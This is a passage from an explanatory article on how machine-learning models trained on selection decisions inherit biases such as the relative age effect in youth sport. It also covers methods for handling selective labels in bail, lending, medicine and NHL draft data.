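The academy can reduce the skew by using birth date to adjust the test results rather than to predict the coaches' decisions. For each test, it subtracts the average result of all eligible children in a child's birth quarter from that child's result. In the example cohort, this turns A + b back into A. The academy then trains the model on the adjusted results without birth quarter, and the model chooses about 100 children from each quarter. If birth quarter stays among the features, the model can add the bonus back.

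Another method is to include birth quarter during training and then enter the same quarter for everyone when scoring. This removes only the preference that coaches show beyond the test results. With the half-bonus test, the split narrows from 169 and 44 to 134 and 69. With the full-bonus test, nothing changes because birth quarter had no weight in the model.

Tong and colleagues recommend that future studies either include birth quarter as a covariate, an extra feature that accounts for age, or analyse each quarter separately. They hope this will separate talent from the effects of age. The covariate may not do this when the label is a coach's decision. If coaches respond to the same speed and strength that the tests measure, birth quarter will add little, and the tests will look as important as before.

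Another weakness of subtracting averages is that it assumes the eligible children in every quarter are equally able on average. If weaker late-born children have already given up the sport, the late-born children who remain are better than average, and the adjustment will hide this.

### What sprint and jump tests pick up

Studies of selected players suggest that physical tests carry information about age and maturity. In *Talented but Not Chosen*, Bonito, Teles and colleagues (2025) examined 360 boys whom Portugal's district associations had sent to a national under-14 tournament. They used hand and wrist X-rays to estimate each boy's bone age, a measure of biological maturity. Body size and grip strength differed between birth quarters, but not significantly once the researchers adjusted for bone age. A model without birth dates can therefore still pick up some of the difference between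 birth quarters through height and strength.

*Selection dependent differences in youth elite basketball players* (2024) reports that jumping was the only physical skill in which selected players were significantly better. Once the researchers controlled for relative age and maturity, models containing the physical tests no longer significantly distinguished selected from unselected players. The tests may still have contained other useful information, since a real but modest effect can fail to reach significance.

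The problem could be worse where selection depends on very few qualities. In *Predictors of selection into an elite level youth football academy*, researchers followed 110 Dutch boys aged 8 to 12 and measured their fitness, coordination, technique and psychology over four years. The best predictor of who got into the academy was a 30-metre sprint, and adding the other measurements didn't improve the prediction. A model trained on those decisions would select players almost entirely on sprint speed.

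### A model of coaches' choices in Yunnan

Tong and colleagues tested 398 children, 311 boys and 87 girls, at the Yunnan camp in October 2024. The provincial football association's coaches classed 142 of them as elite. The features included body size, sprinting, standing long jump, dribbling, passing, two personality scales and four ratings that the association's coaches gave after watching small-sided games. For each of four groups, the researchers set aside about a fifth of the children as a test set and trained three kinds of model on the rest.

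| Group | Players (elite) | Test set | Test AUC (95% interval) | Cross-validation AUC | Most important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-8 | 66 (21) | 14 | 0.900 (0.644–1.000) | 0.978 | Dribbling, long jump, sprint |
| Under-10 | 85 (33) | 17 | 0.957 (0.818–1.000) | 0.804 | Dribbling, sprint, long jump |
| Under-12 boys | 160 (59) | 32 | 0.954 (0.875–1.000) | 0.897 | Left-foot shooting, dribbling, long jump |
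| Under-12 girls | 87 (29) | 18 | 0.944 (0.740–1.000) | 0.931 | Coaches' tactical rating, long jump, dribbling |

These AUCs are high, but the test sets are tiny. The published precision and recall imply that the under-8 test set contained four elite children and ten others. An AUC of 0.900 therefore means that the model ranked the elite child higher in 36 of the 40 possible pairs of one elite child and one other. The researchers also picked the best of the three models for each group by its AUC on the test set, which favours whichever model happened to suit those few children. Among the under-10s, the AUC was much lower in cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly held back part of the training data and tested the model on it.

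Tong and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features behind it, to find out which features mattered. Dribbling speed and long jump ranked in the top three in every group. In the under-8s, the elite children jumped 1.58 metres on average and the others 1.46. Age may explain part of that gap, but the data include no birth dates, so the size of that part is unknown. The under-8s ranged from 7.0 to 8.9 years old, so some could have been nearly two years older than others, about twice the age difference that a one-year age group allows.

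For the under-12 girls, the most important feature was the coaches' rating of tactical play. Coaches from the same association supplied both this rating and the label, so the model was partly using one set of coaches' opinions to predict another. Tang and colleagues warn about this overlap in other studies that used coaches' ratings as features.

Tong and colleagues then used the under-12 boys' model to look for overlooked players. A month after the camp, national selectors had chosen 15 of the 160 boys, and the provincial coaches had already picked 14 of those 15. The researchers scored all 160 boys and described another 15 as potentially undervalued, because the model gave them at least 0.7 but the national selectors had left them out. They published details of the top five. The provincial coaches had classed all five as elite, so only the national selectors could have overlooked them.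 The model's high scores for these boys are unsurprising because it was trained on the provincial coaches' choices, and most of the 160 boys were in its training data.

The model was no better at finding the national players than the provincial coaches had been. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 58 boys, including 13 of the 15 national players, while the coaches' list of 59 included 14. Its ranking was somewhat informative, because six of its top 15 were national players, whereas a random 15 from the coaches' list would have included three or four. But the national choice is also a selection label, so if national selectors favour older boys too, their choices will seem to confirm a model with the same bias.

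Even with a large test set, an AUC of 0.95 would measure only agreement with the coaches, because their decisions define the positive cases. In the example cohort, a model that copies the coaches' decisions perfectly has an AUC of 1.00 on those decisions, while a model that ranks children by true ability has an AUC of 0.99. AUC barely distinguishes the two models, although selecting children with the first would give 83 of the 400 places to the wrong children.

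### Who stays at a German academy

The German academy's coaches were choosing among boys who had already won places there, and these finer distinctions are harder to predict. In *Prediction of talent selection in elite male youth soccer across 7 seasons*, Altmann and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69 for their best model. Its predictions matched the coaches' decisions less closely than the Yunnan models' predictions matched those of a different set of coaches, but this doesn't make it a worse guide to talent.

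The model was particularly weak at predicting deselection, or the release of a player. Zhou and colleagues report 75% accuracy, 84% precision and 85% recall. These figures imply that the academy kept players in about 80% of cases, so always predicting "kept" would have been more accurate than the model. They also imply that the model identified only about a third of the released players.

Altmann and colleagues included relative age among the features and saw no clear pattern in the importance of age. Relative age may still have influenced the coaches' decisions. Sprinting and jumping were among the most important features, and if they already reflected the advantage of being older, birth date would have added little information.

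The weaknesses of these two studies are common in the field. Tang and colleagues judged 16 of the 27 studies they reviewed (59%) to be at high risk of bias, most often because of the analysis. Many studies did not report the athletes' biological maturity. Few researchers tested their models on athletes from somewhere else (external validation), and Zhou and colleagues found no report of it in any of the 20 football studies they reviewed. The reviews cover some of the same papers, so they aren't independent evidence.

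Tang and colleagues regard external validation as a test of whether a model has captured real regularities in how athletes develop rather than the habits of one place. It can't show this when the labels are selection decisions, because many clubs prefer older children. A model that has learned this preference at one club will pass the test at another where coaches share it.

### Physical differences without a birth-date skew

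Selection doesn't always favour older children. Larkin, Wijekulasuriya and Greer (2025), in *Talent identification of 12-year old male Australian rules footballers*, studied 168 boys who applied to a specialist sports school between 2013 and 2019. Four coaches chose 48 of them. Birth quarter had no significant effect on who got in, but physique did. On average, the selected boys were 5.4 cm taller than the others, jumped about 5 cm higher, and did better in a sprint and an endurance run. A model using height, jump and endurance predicted selection with an AUC of 0.88.

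Perhaps the coaches wanted good athletes, and athletic ability had little to do with birth date among these applicants. Or they may have favoured early developers. Larkin and colleagues raise this possibility and call their lack of maturity measurements a major limitation. The sample was also small, with only 48 places. An even split would put twelve in each birth quarter, so the study could easily have missed a moderate skew.

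A model trained on these decisions might show no skew by birth quarter and still reject late developers.

### An audit by birth quarter

An auditor can check a model for a birth-date skew without knowing any child's true ability.

1. Identify the decision that the model will inform, and list everyone eligible for it, including the children whom coaches have rejected.
2. Score everyone on the list, and group the scores by birth quarter.
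3. Compare the average scores, and the proportion of each quarter above the model's cut-off. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between Q1 and Q4.
4. Compare these proportions with the coaches' own selection rates for the same children.

In the example cohort, this would show that a model with the full-bonus test favours older children exactly as much as the coaches do, and that a model with the half-bonus test still favours them, but less.

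Detecting the bias requires comparing the scores themselves across birth quarters. Tang and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's AUC, error rates and calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) are similar across quarters. These checks are sensible when the label is sound, but a model that perfectly copied biased coaches would pass them all. It would make no errors in any quarter when measured against the coaches' decisions, and it would correctly predict that they will pick about 17% of Q1 children and 4% of Q4 children.

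The list must also include everyone eligible, because the skew is harder to see among those selected. In the example cohort, the average total is 0.75 higher in Q1 than in Q4. Among the 400 children selected, the gap is only about 0.12, because late-born children had to be exceptionally able to get in.

Peñín-Grandes, Mesonero-García and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling pathways*, found something similar at a professional club's academy in Spain. Of its 80 players, 61 were born in the first half of the year, but playing time did not differ significantly between birth quarters. The study also reports a highly significant difference between quarters in how many players the club proposed to keep, but that test compared those numbers with an even split across quarters. The club proposed to keep 32 of its 35 Q1 players and all 10 of its Q4 players. An auditor of a model for retaining players should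 use the current squad as the eligible population, and would find little wrong. For a recruitment model, the eligible population is all the boys the club could have signed.

The Portuguese tournament shows how a skew can build up over several decisions. National selectors later took 7.7% of the tournament's Q1 players, 14.1% of those from Q2, 2.8% from Q3 and none from Q4, though chance could explain the difference between Q1 and Q2. Only 28 of the 360 boys at the tournament came from Q4, so an audit of the national selectors alone would miss most of what had happened to late-born players.

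Scores are more informative than selections when numbers are small. With 25 children per quarter, a gap of 0.75 between the average scores in Q1 and Q4 would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. If ten of these 100 children were selected, about four would be from Q1 and one from Q4, which is too few to draw any conclusion.

Whether a gap in scores is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In a model meant to find future professionals, the gap is a warning sign, but part of it may reflect real differences in ability created by earlier selection and coaching. The audit is therefore best done on children at the first point of selection. If maturity measurements are available, the auditor should repeat the comparison for early and late developers.

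## When outcomes are known only for those selected

If an academy trains its model on a later outcome, such as the skills test at eighteen, the model no longer copies the coaches' decisions, but the academy has labels only for the players it kept. Data on the professional careers of drafted hockey players are likewise limited to players who were selected.

Outcome labels help a good deal in the example cohort. Suppose the academy later measures ability perfectly in the 400 children the coaches selected, and trains a model to predict it from the coaches' score and birth quarter. Among selected children with equal scores, those from Q4 are 0.75 better than those from Q1, so the model learns to subtract the age bonus. A model without birth quarter could not make this correction and would still rank the children in the coaches' order. With selection labels, by contrast, adding birth quarter either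 made no difference or made the skew worse.

The coaches rejected 83 of the 400 most able children. All 83 scored below the threshold of 1.33, and the training data contain no outcomes for children who scored that low. A straight line fitted to the selected children and extended below the threshold happens to get these 83 right, because the age bonus in the example is the same at every score. In a real academy, the bonus might be larger or smaller below the threshold, and nothing in the data would show the difference.

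### When the selected can stand in for everyone

Let Y be the outcome a child would have after selection, and let S = 1 if the coaches select the child. With selective labels, training estimates P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1), the success rate of selected children with features x. The academy wants P(Y = 1 | X = x), the success rate of all such children, which is a weighted average:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(S = 1 | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) + P(S = 0 | x) · P(Y = 1 | x, S = 0).

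The records supply every term except the last one, the success rate that the rejected children would have had.

The academy can do without it if two conditions hold. *Independence* means that, among children with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians also call this "missing at random" or "selection on observables". *Overlap*, or positivity, means that every kind of child in the population has some chance of selection. If both hold, the selected children with features x are a fair sample of all children with features x, so the two groups have the same success rate.

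Independence fails when selectors use information that isn't in the file. Suppose 100 boys have identical test results. The coaches watch them play and take 30, of whom 18 later pass the skills test. Of the 70 they reject, 21 would have passed. The model learns a pass rate of 60%, while the true rate for all 100 is 39%. The error is larger when coaches are better at judging players, because the boys they choose differ more from the boys they reject.

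Overlap fails when selectors always reject a certain kind of person. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives an example from New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The paper argues that such gaps are normal, because the cases that experts find easiest to refuse never produce an outcome. Overlap also fails in the example cohort, because 90% of the children had no chance of selection. Independence still holds exactly, since the coaches follow a recorded score.

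A common correction, *inverse probability weighting*, counts each labelled person 1/P(S = 1 | x) times. A selected boy whose features gave him a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten boys. This corrects an unbalanced sample if both conditions hold. It can't help where the chance is zero, because nobody with those features was selected. It also leaves the 60% in the 100-boy example unchanged, because the boys all have the same features and so the same weight.

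### Bail and the contraction method

Research on selective labels developed around bail decisions. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home, with or without conditions, or in jail. As Liu and colleagues explain, defendants are presumed innocent, so detention should be reserved for those most likely to miss their court date or commit another crime. Judges make this decision millions of times a year, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examined whether machine learning could improve it.

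When a model would have detained someone whom the judge released, researchers can look up what that person did, but they have no such record for people whom the judge detained and the model would have released. D'Amour had the same problem when he advised a company that made small loans. He could check the model's decision to refuse a loan that the loan officers had approved, but not its decision to approve one they had refused.

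*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way round this that uses differences in how often judges release defendants. The method, called *contraction*, needs a court that assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose Judge Adams hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 160 fail to return to court. Judge Brook also hears 1,000 cases but releases only 600 defendants, of whom 90 fail to return. A researcher would test whether a model could do better than Brook at the same release rate as follows.

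1. Take the 800 defendants released by Adams, the more lenient judge. Their outcomes are all on file.
2. Use the model to rank them from riskiest to safest.
3. Remove the 200 riskiest, which leaves 600, the number Brook released.
4. Count the failures among those 600. If there are 70, the model's failure rate is 70 out of 1,000 cases, or 7%, against Brook's 9%.

The researcher never has to guess what a detained defendant would have done. The comparison is fair even if the judges noticed things that nobody wrote down, because random assignment gives Adams and Brook defendants who are similar in unrecorded ways too.

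Contraction can't evaluate a release rate above 80%, because outcomes are unknown for the people Adams detained. It also keeps Adams's 200 detentions in place. A model working alone might have released some of those people, so the 7% describes Adams and the model in sequence. If Adams had good reasons for those detentions, based on information the model lacks, the model alone would do worse.

Random assignment also allows an exact comparison of the two judges, even though many outcomes are missing. D'Amour explains how, using a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. If F is the unknown number of defendants in each judge's 1,000 cases who would fail to return, then F is the same for both judges, apart from chance. Adams detained F − 160 of these defendants and Brook detained F − 90, so F cancels out and Brook stopped 70 more failures. Brook also detained 200 more people in total, so the other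 130 would have returned to court. Whether preventing 70 missed court dates justifies jailing those 130 people is a question about values.

Contraction is hard to apply directly to football academies because they don't receive boys at random. The example cohort still shows why lenient selectors are valuable. If its coaches had taken 800 children rather than 400, they would have chosen about 309 from Q1 and 106 from Q4, which is still badly skewed. But every child in the top 10% for ability would have been among the 800. A model trained on their outcomes, with birth quarter as a feature, could then narrow the group to 400, with 100 from each quarter.

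### Cases on which all the experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement between selectors, whereas contraction relies on disagreement. They first train a model to predict the selectors' decisions, which is possible because every case has a decision. Where the predicted chance of selection is very low (below 5% in their experiments), they assume that the selectors are right and fill in the outcome the selectors expected. They then train the outcome model on both the real and the assumed outcomes.

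The researchers tried this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which received 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome, known only for investigated reports, was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. Adding the assumed labels made no difference to overall performance. Few reports were almost certain to be dismissed, and the ordinary model already predicted a fairly low risk for those.

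De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data so that confident dismissals were always correct. The ordinary model did badly on the dismissed reports, and the method fixed this. The problem appeared only when the test data included the assumed labels. The experiment shows what the method can do if experts are right, but it can't establish whether they are. The researchers left cases where experts share misconceptions or biases to future work.

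The relative age effect is such a case. All the coaches in the example cohort see the same age bonus, so they would all reject the same 3,600 children. The method would label all of these children "not good enough", including the 83 who belong among the ablest 400. The outcome label for those children would again record only whether coaches selected them.

It is hard to know how often experts make the same mistake. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict defendants' misconduct. If only a fifth of judges made a particular mistake, judges would usually still disagree too much for the method to apply. The dangerous mistakes are those that nearly everyone makes, because they produce the same agreement that expertise would.

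The method is safer when used as a warning. If a model trained on outcomes gives high scores to people whom experts reject without hesitation, either the model or the experts must be wrong, and someone should review those cases.

Medical datasets often rely on a cruder version of the same assumption. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes datasets that count every untested patient as healthy. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women with certain symptoms have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the men but only 40% of the women. The records will show the disease in 16% of the men and 8% of the women. A model trained on these records would recommend fewer tests for women, preserving the gap in testing.

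Chang and Wiens replace the untested patients' zeros with the model's own estimates and refit the model repeatedly, accounting for how likely each patient was to be tested. In simulations, this reduced the difference in performance between groups without lowering the AUC. But the method assumes that the recorded features contain everything relevant to both the disease and the decision to test. The model also learns nothing about patients whom doctors never test.

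### Bounds on the missing outcomes

A more cautious approach is to leave the missing outcomes blank and calculate every answer compatible with the records. Econometricians call this *partial identification*. Among the 100 boys with identical test results, 18 are known to have passed and 70 have no recorded outcome. If none of the 70 would have passed, the pass rate is 18%, and if all of them would have, it is 88%. The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of the outcomes are missing, so adding more boys selected in the same way wouldn't narrow it.

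Researchers can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much rejected people differ from selected people. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes that the odds of success among people without labels differ from the odds among similar people with labels by at most a factor Γ (gamma). The selected boys' pass rate of 60% means odds of 1.5. With Γ = 2, the rejected boys' odds must lie between 0.75 and 3, so their pass rate is between 43% and 75%. The rate for all 100 boys is then between 48% and about 70%.

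The true rate in this example is 39%, which is outside that range. The rejected boys' real odds are 21 to 49, or 0.43, so the range includes the true rate only if the limit is 3.5 or more. No one could tell from the records that a limit of 2 is too small, so the limit has to come from outside knowledge of how much the coaches see that the tests miss.

The range is often narrower when the aim is to compare a model with the selectors. D'Amour notes that the only unknown outcomes that matter are those of people the model would accept and the selectors refused. In the example cohort, a model that corrects for age would admit 83 rejected children out of 4,000, so only about 2% of the cohort is in doubt. But the comparison depends on those 83. Without assumptions, the records are compatible with all of them being overlooked talents and with none of them being any good, unless the academy deliberately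 admits some children it would normally reject.

Missing labels can also hide a model's worst mistakes. Mansouri measures these with *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss among the cases with the largest losses, such as the worst 5%. In his simplest illustration, a quarter of a population has labels, half of them 0 and half 1. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so they perform equally badly on the labelled cases. If every missing label is 0, the average error in the worst half of the population is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If every missing label is 1, these figures are reversed, so the labelled cases can't show which model is better by this measure.

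Mansouri also compared three models on data from the American lender LendingClub. The 2012 sample contained 390,644 applications, but repayment outcomes were known for only 53,367 loans. A model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest loss in the worst 5% of cases when judged on those loans alone, but the highest when that loss was estimated for all applicants. The ranking for all applicants depends heavily on extrapolation, because almost half of them had credit scores below 660 and the lender issued no loans in that group.

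Mansouri got better evidence by hiding about 55% of the known repayment outcomes and comparing his estimates with the truth. When he assumed that the hidden loans behaved like similar visible ones (Γ = 1), the method ranked every pair of models and got 16 of 120 comparisons wrong. When he set Γ to 3 to match the difference he had built in, a value a real lender wouldn't know, the method ranked 37 of the 60 pairs in the worst-5% comparison, all correctly, and left 23 undecided.

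The same experiment suggests which missing outcomes to look for first. Mansouri ranked the loans with hidden outcomes by how much each outcome could change the estimated loss. Revealing about 16% of the outcomes in that order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, while revealing 16% at random removed 16%. This works for outcomes that exist but are missing from the file, such as a patient's treatment at another hospital. It doesn't work for loans the bank never made, because they have no repayment outcome to look up.

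In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study when bounds can prove that an existing rule is worse than it needs to be. They judge a rule by its error rate in each of two groups and by the difference between the groups' selection rates. The *frontier* consists of the rules that can't be improved on one of these measures without getting worse on another.

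Their test favors the existing rule by filling in each missing label with that rule's prediction. Suppose a rule rejects a certain type of applicant, but past selectors accepted 80 out of 100 such applicants, and 60 of those 80 succeeded. The test assumes that the 20 without labels would have failed. Even then, accepting all 100 would be right 60 times and rejecting them all only 40 times, so the rule is wrong about this type whatever the missing labels are. If selectors had accepted only 40 and 30 had succeeded, assuming that the other 60 would have failed would make rejection right 70 times, and the test couldn't show that the rule was wrong.

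Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if an alternative rule lowers both groups' error rates under this assumption, without widening the gap in selection rates, it does so whatever the missing labels are. The proof requires recorded successes and failures for every kind of person, so it doesn't apply to coaches who always reject the same kinds of children, because those children have no recorded outcomes.

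### ECG models that ranked untested patients backwards

Missing outcomes can make a model's scores too high or leave them uncertain, and they can also reverse the order in which it ranks people. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with dangerously reduced blood flow to the heart. Doctors can confirm the condition only by catheterisation, a procedure in which they thread a tube into the heart's arteries, and few patients undergo it. Some forms of the condition show clearly on an ECG, but others can occur with a normal one.

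A patient with a normal ECG has catheterisation only if something else worries the doctor, such as severe symptoms or a blood test result. Patients with normal ECGs who have the procedure are therefore unusually likely to be ill. A model that receives only the ECG can learn from them that a normal ECG is a sign of disease. Similarly, a slow boy might get into a football academy only because he is exceptionally skilful. If the slow boys in the records all turn out well, a model may learn to prefer slow boys.

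Schubert and colleagues built a simulation with two forms of disease. One becomes more likely as the ECG signal gets stronger. The other affects about 32% of patients regardless of the ECG, but usually produces a warning sign that doctors see but that isn't in the model's data. Doctors test 90% of patients with the warning sign. Among the rest, they test 5% of those with the weakest ECG signal and 90% of those with the strongest. These settings give the following rates of disease.

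| Patients | Weakest ECG signal | Strongest ECG signal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 56% |
| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model trained on tested patients correctly learns that, among them, the weakest signal goes with the highest risk. The opposite is true among untested patients, and the model's AUC for them is 0.38, worse than guessing. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of a test, estimated from the ECG alone, left the AUC at 0.38. Weighting by the true chance, which also depends on the warning sign, raised it to 0.64. Training the model only on the form of disease that an ECG can show also raised it to 0.64.

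The researchers then looked for the same reversal in real patients. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had catheterisation at an American hospital, to predict which would need a stent or bypass surgery. The models did this fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. For patients who did not have catheterisation, the researchers used deaths and other serious heart events within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease. The models' AUCs in this group were 0.38 to 0.48.

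This fits the theory, but the change of outcome may explain part of the drop. As Schubert and colleagues acknowledge, patients can die or have a heart event for reasons unrelated to a blocked artery. Doctors may also decide against catheterising very frail patients, whose deaths would then count as errors even if the model had classified their arteries correctly.

A second experiment varied the training label. Using ECGs from patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries examined, the researchers trained one model to detect blocked arteries and another to detect unstable angina, a condition that often leaves the ECG normal. They then applied both models to the untested American patients. The blocked-artery model had an AUC of 0.71, and the rate of serious events rose from 2.7% in its lowest-scoring tenth of patients to 30.5% in its highest-scoring tenth. The angina model had an AUC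 of 0.31, and the rate fell from 34.3% in its lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in its highest.

The angina result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a patient with a heart attack counts as not having unstable angina in the Chongqing data. A model trained on these data to detect angina would therefore give heart attacks low scores even if doctors tested everybody. The model's AUC for serious events was already 0.40, worse than chance, among American patients who had catheterisation. Selective testing may have made the reversal worse, but it probably didn't cause all of it. The simulation proves that such a reversal can happen, and the three models trained at the American hospital are better evidence than the angina result that it does happen.

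### Asking doctors what would have happened

Some selection decisions hide the outcome permanently. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. Researchers have often recorded these deaths as failures to recover, so a model trained on such records partly learns to predict when doctors and families withdraw life support.

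*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 such patients from one American hospital. The outcome is unknown for 1,429 of them because life support was withdrawn or another fatal complication occurred. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from "no chance" to "more likely than not", and mostly chose the lowest two, which mean a chance of 1% or less.

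The researchers trained some models only on the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, and others on the experts' estimates as well. They measured accuracy on the known outcomes with AUC and the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). For the other patients, they measured the average distance between the model's prediction and the experts' estimate.

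| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Decision trees, with experts' estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The AUCs are almost identical, so a developer who checked only AUC on patients with known outcomes would see no reason to prefer one model to another. But for patients whose outcomes are unknown, the first model's predictions differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average. A difference that large could determine whether a family continues life support.

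Moving predictions closer to the experts' estimates made them less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Of these patients, 68% recovered, so predicting a 68% chance for each would produce a Brier score of 0.218. Both neural networks that used the experts' estimates scored worse. They also gave extra weight to patients with poor outcomes, which pushed their predictions down further. The decision trees, which did not use this weighting, achieved a better compromise between accuracy and agreement with the experts.

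The models can't fit both groups because they use only basic information, such as age, initial heart rhythm and response to pain, and patients who look alike on these features may have very different prospects. Perhaps the doctors who withdrew life support saw signs of severe brain damage that the features don't include. If so, independence fails, and the model trained on known outcomes is far too optimistic about the patients whose life support was withdrawn. Or perhaps the experts are too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues took the top of each range as the expert's estimate, except for the highest range, which was open-ended, so they didn't exaggerate the pessimism. No record can show which explanation is right, and the researchers describe the estimates as expert belief, not as what would have happened.

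Experts' estimates are still more informative than a rule that counts every death after withdrawal as proof that recovery was impossible. But the experts have learned from the same kind of records, in which patients with a poor prognosis rarely had the chance to prove it wrong. An academy would have a similar problem if it asked its coaches how the rejected boys would have turned out, because the coaches' answers would probably include the age bonus.

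## What the careers of drafted hockey players show

The National Hockey League (NHL), North America's top professional ice hockey league, holds an annual draft in which teams take turns picking young players, mostly aged 18 or older. Teams generally start with the players they rate highest, so a player's *draft slot*, his place in the order, reflects how good they thought he was. His later career gives some idea of whether they were right.

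Deaner, Lowen and Cobley (2013), in *Born at the Wrong Time*, used these records to test whether teams underrate late-born players. They followed 2,736 Canadians, excluding goalkeepers, drafted from 1980 to 2006. Canadian youth hockey has a 1 January cut-off, and the draftees showed the usual skew, with 36% born in the first quarter of the year and 14.5% in the last. Once drafted, however, the late-born players tended to have more successful careers.

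| Birth quarter | Draftees | Average draft slot | Played in the NHL | 400 or more games | 200 or more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 985 | 119 | 48% | 13% | 8% |
| Q2 | 820 | 114 | 53% | 18% | 13% |
| Q3 | 535 | 124 | 55% | 21% | 15% |
| Q4 | 396 | 99 | 65% | 25% | 17% |

Teams drafted Q4 players about 20 slots earlier than Q1 players on average, so they evidently saw some of the difference. To test whether they saw all of it, Deaner and colleagues compared players with the same draft slot, position, height and draft year. Q3 and Q4 players still had an estimated advantage of about 160 games over Q1 players. That estimate comes from a Tobit model, a regression for outcomes that are often zero, and it overstates the gap in games actually played. The researchers also estimated that a Q1 player could expect to play as many games as a Q3 player drafted 45 slots later or a Q4 player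 drafted 43 slots later.

The gap was about as large among the first 30 picks, where teams take the most care, and it didn't shrink over the 27 years. The timing of players' entry into the draft didn't explain it either. Before 2005, young players had to opt in, and a late-born player might have gained by waiting a year. Players drafted after their first year of eligibility did outperform their draft slots, but accounting for this barely changed the birth-quarter estimates.

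A team might reasonably prefer an older player who could help it sooner. But the draft has its own cut-off in mid-September, so a player born in November is among the oldest in his draft year, and one born in February is younger. Q1 players were also less likely to play even a single game.

### An estimate that seems to vanish

Wang, Csiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Age effects in NHL draftees*, studied 10,485 players of all nationalities and positions from the drafts of 1980 to 2024. About 17% achieved permanence, which the researchers define as at least five seasons and 268 games. The study uses *hazard ratios*, which compare the rates at which two groups reach a milestone. Q3 players reached permanence at 1.39 times the rate of Q1 players (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.75), and Q4 players reached it at 1.25 times the Q1 rate.

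Wang and colleagues then report that accounting for draft position lowers the ratios to 1.00 for Q3 and 1.001 for Q4. Taken at face value, this contradicts the earlier study and would mean that teams had already allowed for late-born players' better prospects by drafting them earlier.

There are good reasons to doubt this reading. According to a note under the results table, the models behind the 1.39 and 1.25 already controlled for draft position. The new confidence interval for Q3, from 0.9976 to 1.0021, is also suspiciously narrow. It is less than a hundredth as wide as the original, and adding one control variable could hardly make an estimate so much more precise.

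The 1.00 looks like an interaction term, which measures how much the Q3 advantage changes from one draft pick to the next. If so, the advantage was about the same for early and late picks, as Deaner and colleagues also found, and the 1.39 describes only the very top of the draft. Without the full model output, the 1.00 is poor evidence that the advantage disappears once draft position is held equal. The 1.39 doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because the larger sample covers the same drafts.

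Wang and colleagues also analysed players drafted since 2005, this time dividing Q3 from Q4 at the draft's cut-off. Players born between 1 July and 14 September, who are young for their group both in youth hockey and at the draft, reached permanence at 1.61 times the rate of Q1 players (1.27 to 2.05). For players born later in the year, who are young in youth hockey but old at the draft, the ratio was 1.24 (0.99 to 1.56). Perhaps scouts underestimate how much a player who has just turned 18 can still improve. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference between these groups may be due to chance.

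### A higher bar or a harder childhood

The same reversal appears in the example cohort, even though late-born children there gain nothing from their disadvantage. The ability needed for selection rises from 0.96 in Q1 to 1.71 in Q4, so the average ability of the selected children also rises, from about 1.49 in Q1 to 1.69 in Q2, 1.90 in Q3 and 2.12 in Q4.

The same thing happens with outstanding children. Each quarter has 20 children in the top 2% for ability, and the coaches select all of them. These 20 make up 12% of the children selected from Q1 but 45% of those selected from Q4, only because the coaches chose so few others from Q4. The difference among hockey draftees is smaller, with 13% against 25% having long careers. Injuries and luck also affect real careers, so the comparison is rough, but a higher bar for later-born players could plausibly account for the whole reversal.

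Wang and colleagues prefer the *underdog hypothesis*, in which relatively young players become better because they have to compete with older ones. *Relative age effects and player pathways in international ice hockey* says these players must "adapt to survive". *The Relative Age Effect in Ice Hockey* (Lemoyne, Trudeau and Grondin, 2023) distinguishes a psychological explanation, in which adversity builds motivation and resilience, from a biological one, in which the late-born players who get through were exceptionally gifted athletes to begin with. The biological explanation is close to the effect of the higher bar in the example cohort.

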